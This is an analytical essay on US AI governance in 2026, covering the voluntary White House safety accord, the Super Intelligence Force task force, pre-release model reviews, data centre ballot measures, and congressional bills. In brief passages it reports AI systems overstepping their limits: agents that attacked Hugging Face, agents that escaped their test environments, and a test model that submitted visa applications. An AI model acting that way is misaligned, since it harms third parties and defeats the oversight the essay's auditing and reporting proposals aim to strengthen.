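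Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That was about a fifth of Leading the Future's initial funding.

If the committee spread $100 million evenly over all 435 House races, it would spend about $230,000 on each, which would rarely matter. It could instead spend $5 million on each of 20 races. The committee could pay for advertisements about other subjects, so it would not have to persuade anyone that AI should go unregulated. A candidate who doubts that guardrails will win many votes has good reason to avoid drawing that much hostile advertising.

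### What the data centre votes measured

On November 3, voters decided directly on one AI issue, the building of data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, and nearly all went against the industry, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B reported that the one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Trump had strongly supported data centres, but in Annenberg's summer survey 54 percent of Republicans opposed new ones in their area, up from 39 percent in the spring.

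These votes are weak evidence of what voters think about frontier models. Opponents complained about bills, water and air pollution, which don't depend on whether a data centre runs a harmless model or a dangerous one. Refusing a data centre may only move it to another town, without changing how any developer tests its systems. The measures also came from places that already had a dispute, so they are not a representative sample of the country.

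Annenberg's two surveys suggest that people treat local data centres and AI regulation as separate issues. Between spring and summer, opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by less than 3 points, too small a change to distinguish from chance. If the same worry about AI explained both answers, they should have moved more closely together.

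The effect of AI safety on the congressional results is harder to judge. Before the election, Quinnipiac found that 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, but people with that preference can still base their vote on other issues. The Democrats' 13-point lead on AI in that poll was almost the same as their 12-point lead in the race for the House, so a Democrat who campaigned for guardrails and won may have won because of the party's general popularity. Claims Journal noted that many candidates of both parties ran against AI expansion, so some voters had no candidate on their ballot who opposed guardrails. A better test would compare candidates of the same party who took different positions on frontier models in similar districts.

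## What did the government do after these reactions?

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House meeting that Speaker Johnson had announced. Trump then created a task force to report by February 12, 2027, on what the federal government should do about AI. Officials continued to review frontier models before release, while Trump kept publicly rejecting new limits. None of the main AI safety bills became law.

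The September dispute led directly to the accord, and the accord led to the task force. For most of the government's later actions, the evidence does not show that the dispute caused them.

| Date (2026) | Event | Evidence of a link to the September reactions |
|---|---|---|
| September 29 | White House meeting and accord | Strong: Johnson announced the meeting on September 15, in the middle of the dispute |
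| October 4 and 15 | Trump announces the task force, which then adopts a charter | Good: one of its jobs is to carry out the accord |
| By early October | Commerce Department has reviewed models from three companies | None: the reviews rest on the June order |
| Early November | AP reports that testing center staff answer informally to the White House | None known |
| November | Miller replaces Wiles; Bessent and Lutnick quarrel in public | None: the causes reported are the midterms and chips for China |
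| November and December | Casar and Sanders renew their calls for bans | Weak: they began their campaign before Trump's posts |

### The accord of September 29

Trump and Johnson hosted the executives at a lunch in the East Room. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signatories as Trump, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Kinnard (2026) reported in *'We can't stifle it': Trump says AI leaders 'have to self-police'* that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also attended. Amazon and Microsoft attended but did not sign, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

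The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls" and to work with an outside auditor who would assess whether they were effective. Each would also form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord has no penalties or timeline. It leaves room for a later law, with the remark that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Johnson described the accord as "a statement of principles". Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. No court could enforce a moral duty, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might charge a signatory that never hired an auditor with deceiving consumers, as it has often charged companies that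 broke public promises about privacy. The FTC would find it much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

Johnson clearly played a part in the meeting, and the accord includes the outside auditors he had said he liked. But Zuckerberg may have had more influence on the text. He reportedly pitched the accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Earlier that month, he had lobbied against the new regulator that Bessent helped design. The accord gave Trump something to show a worried public without creating that regulator, whether or not Zuckerberg intended this.

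Trump said the companies were "really going to be policing each other", but the steps they promised don't set that up. Each company's auditors report to its own board, so its rivals learn nothing about how fast it is training a model or how carefully it watches its agents. A company that would slow down if it could trust the others still can't check on them. Amodei had asked two weeks earlier for limits on the pace of development, and the promised steps include none. He signed, but told reporters that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

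The best evidence for self-regulation that week came from outside the accord. On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that pacing "sometimes" meant not training a model at all. The halt supports Johnson's claim that a company can slow itself down, but it was one decision by one company, and OpenAI had been under unusual scrutiny since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

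Outside experts were divided on the accord. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought it balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. Robin Jia, also at the university, doubted that the country should rely so much on self-policing when the consequences of accidents would grow as the models did. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, which limits how much signing the accord could change.

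Trump's position had changed less than the ceremony suggested, because he consistently refused any limit that the government could enforce. Earlier the same day, he said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology and promised that the government would not support calls for guardrails. Within hours, he signed a page of guardrails that included audits and internal controls.

Trump took a similar position on China. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked on September 29, since America was leading. During Xi's visit the week before, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. It could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it sets no safety standard, so it falls well short of the agreement Cantwell and her colleagues wanted. The reactions to Trump's posts probably didn't produce the channel, because AI was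 already likely to be on the summit's agenda before he posted.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on Truth Social on Sunday, October 4. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), Trump had been trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", and on September 29 he had signed an order telling agencies to use the new term. The task force therefore deals with AI in general, whereas Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence, meaning machines that match or surpass people.

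The task force's members adopted its charter at their first official meeting on October 15. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this started the 120-day period for the task force's report. That period ends on February 12, 2027, or on February 1 if counted from Trump's post. The report is therefore likely to come too late to help any bill in the current Congress, which ends on January 3.

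Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group and is often called Trump's AI czar. He once led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where he oversaw FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates brokers. Bessent's side had wanted to copy FINRA for AI. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who runs the federal government's personnel office. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the body has no statutory authority and no budget. It can make recommendations, but compelling a company requires the powers of a member's own department.

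*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists Vance, Hegseth, Bessent and Sacks as members. Bessent had worked on a new regulator and Sacks had opposed one, while Hegseth's department was fighting Anthropic in court. Curi reported that Clayton was expected to unify the group, much as he does with the intelligence agencies. The group might produce a compromise that lasts because every faction has agreed to it, or a report vague enough for all of them to sign.

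Trump had already narrowed the task force's choices. Kupor said its members were working under Trump's instructions not to hold up innovation and to keep America ahead while finding a safe path. One stated purpose was to prevent "overregulation", according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Kupor suggested that different agencies might eventually each regulate part of AI, though he thought it was too early to know.

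At the October 15 meeting, Trump's task force asked the president's science and technology advisers for a report on AI risk. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last subject comes close to loss of control, a danger Trump had called a hoax a month before. Sacks, a critic of new rules, co-chairs the council that will write the report, so he will help describe the risks that might justify such rules, though his role doesn't determine what the report will find.

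According to the White House, the members did not discuss any new laws or rules that day. They did send the companies a warning, in which the leaders wrote that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

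Michael is to build a system through which developers give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This would fill a gap, because no federal rule required OpenAI to report an incident like the one in July. But a voluntary system depends on companies trusting the people who read the reports, and companies have reason to distrust these readers. Michael works for the department that blacklisted Anthropic. Ferguson had opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, over agents that escaped their test environments. A company's lawyers might well advise it to tell them as little as possible.

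Aviation has partly solved this problem. Pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which removes their names before the aviation regulator sees the reports, and a pilot who reports promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The task force could adopt a similar rule for minor AI incidents and still penalize concealment. It would lose some power to punish carelessness but would hear about more accidents.

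### Audits and boards in place of a regulator

Kupor gave Curi the administration's fullest argument for relying on the accord. He and other officials believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have such serious consequences under securities law that they can rival traditional government oversight.

Suppose an auditor tells a developer's board that its agents can escape from the test network. If the company then assures investors that its controls are sound, investors who lose money when the truth comes out can sue for fraud, and the SEC can bring its own case. Shareholders may also sue directors who ignored the warning. A written audit makes these cases easier to prove, so directors have a personal reason to act on it.

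This pressure protects investors, but most of the people a runaway agent might harm are not investors. A hospital that lost its records would need some other legal claim. The company could also comply with securities law by disclosing the weakness to its shareholders without fixing it. And because each company chooses its own auditor, a worried board can look for a lenient one. Congress addressed this problem in accounting in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. No federal body inspects AI safety auditors, so Kupor's comparison with government oversight is overstated.

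Kupor also argued that the worst mistake would be to base regulation on "a static set of knowledge". Johnson had likewise argued that laws go out of date. But the accord's steps are far more general than a list of tests. A legal duty to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee would be no more outdated in two years than a promise to have them. The signatories acknowledged that codifying the steps might make sense.

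The accord may still lead to something stronger. It encourages the companies to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", which Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer, considered an overlooked concession by Trump. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he predicted that Clayton would implicitly permit the six companies to form a self-regulatory organization. The task force would then judge whether the organization needed government enforcement. That would revive part of Bessent's plan, but led by the companies rather than the SEC.

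Nguyen thought that nobody would trust six companies to define safety, choose the measurements and judge the results. FINRA is harder for a few firms to control because it has thousands of members and an independent board with directors who represent the public. Nguyen proposed bringing in banks and health-care companies that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups, and letting them complain publicly or to a government overseer when the six companies rejected their advice. These changes would address the fear Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk had raised in September that the three leading labs would dominate, but Amazon, Microsoft and any later competitor could still stay outside.

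Antitrust law is another obstacle if the companies go beyond technical standards and agree to delay their products, because Trump's signature does not exempt them. The FTC chairman's presence might reassure the companies, but it would not stop a state attorney general or a private customer from suing.

### Was the government already licensing models?

While Trump rejected regulation, the Commerce Department was reviewing frontier models under the June order before their release. An October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as licensing in practice.

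The description is well supported. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the administration had forced two Anthropic models off the market in June, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After that, a prudent company would wait until officials seemed satisfied before releasing a powerful model, much as if it needed a licence.

In other respects the arrangement is looser than licensing. A developer that skips the review breaks no law, and Curi named only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as companies whose top models had gone through it. The arrangement also lacks the published criteria, stated reasons for refusal and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework. A company could therefore be held back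 without knowing what standard it had failed to meet, and the public could not tell how demanding a test a released model had passed.

The government was already reviewing models before the September argument, and the companies kept releasing them, so Trump's supporters can't easily claim that review would cripple American AI. The reviews also mean that his critics can't say he left the companies entirely to themselves. The arrangement fits his claim that a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs, since so much depends on what officials decide in each case. But it began in June, and there is no evidence that the September reactions made it stricter.

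The center that tests the models also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In early November, an Associated Press report, carried as PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), revealed that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center is an independent division of the Commerce Department.

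The request raised doubts because the White House had a stake in the results. Trump had called the gravest fears a hoax and told the country that the companies could police themselves. A finding that a popular model was hard to control would embarrass him, and staff who brief his aides first may feel pressure to soften it. The administration, which had already punished Anthropic, could also use a bad result against a company it disliked. Because the arrangement is informal, no published order states who may see the results or ask for changes, which makes either abuse harder to detect.

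The White House also has a legitimate reason to want quick access, since a direct line from the testers would be more reliable than the chance remark that alerted officials to the flaw in Anthropic's model in June. The administration could keep this access and protect the center's independence by putting the arrangement in writing and publishing a summary of each review that officials outside the center could not edit. The center was never as independent as a court or a central bank, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which a political appointee runs.

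### Wiles's departure and the feuds after the midterms

Susie Wiles was the first senior White House official to leave after the November 3 election. Trump named Stephen Miller, best known for his hard line on immigration, to replace her as chief of staff, according to AFP's *'Under the bus': Feuds grip Trump's White House after midterms* (2026). Wiles had been Bessent's most important ally on AI oversight and had helped him get the June order signed. The task force, which was due to report to Trump and Wiles, will now presumably report to Trump and Miller.

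The Information reported that the White House was moving to fill a "void" on AI and cyber policy after the staff changes. AI had never been Wiles's formal job, so her successor did not automatically inherit the work. Clayton could take over much of it, but he also has to run the intelligence community and has no authority over the other members' departments.

AFP presents Wiles's exit as a consequence of the midterms. Vance said the day after the vote that "the reason we lost is the war", meaning the war with Iran. He may have had his own reasons for blaming the war, but neither his remark nor AFP's account suggests that Wiles lost her job over AI.

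Bessent and Lutnick were meanwhile fighting in public. On CNBC on November 13, Bessent criticized the Commerce Department for not blacklisting Megaspeed, a company accused of moving Nvidia chips to China. They then spent nearly 20 hours on the same plane to Asia and ignored each other at a signing ceremony in Manila. Trump denied that he planned to fire Lutnick but acknowledged that the two disagreed, saying that one wanted good relations with China and the other wanted "a blow-up". A White House spokesman said all agencies were "in lockstep".

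This quarrel was about who may buy American chips, not whether developers should test their models. It could still affect safety policy, because Lutnick's department runs the model reviews and Bessent has been one of the cabinet's strongest supporters of oversight. If the two aren't speaking, the reviews lose a powerful defender just as the White House is taking a closer interest in them.

The same scandal, which involved an alleged Chinese spy, forced Huang to resign as head of Nvidia less than seven weeks after he signed the accord. A contract would still bind Nvidia under a new chief executive, but the accord was a moral promise, and Huang's successor could reasonably question how far it applies to Nvidia now.

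### Congress after September

Neither chamber appears to have held a hearing, markup or vote on any of the five main AI safety bills between the end of September and early December. The House was away until after the election, and Senator Cruz's committee had not held the markup he said it was working on. The task force also gave hesitant members a new reason to wait, because Johnson had wanted the White House to take the lead and it was now seeking 120 days.

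Reason reported in November that Representative Casar had named a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This is narrower than the ban on superintelligence that he and Sanders had introduced, and it addresses the development that Amodei cited as a reason to slow down. Recursive self-improvement would still be hard to define, because developers already use AI to write much of their code. A ban on all such help would stop most current work at the leading labs. A rule that people must approve each new training run would be easier to obey and audit, but a company could comply by having someone sign off on plans that no person fully understood.

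In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause and a ban. Newsweek's headline, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, could mislead readers, because the president declares national emergencies and a senator's speech has no legal effect. The speech continued a campaign that began before Trump's posts, as Sanders had written to the companies about a pause in August.
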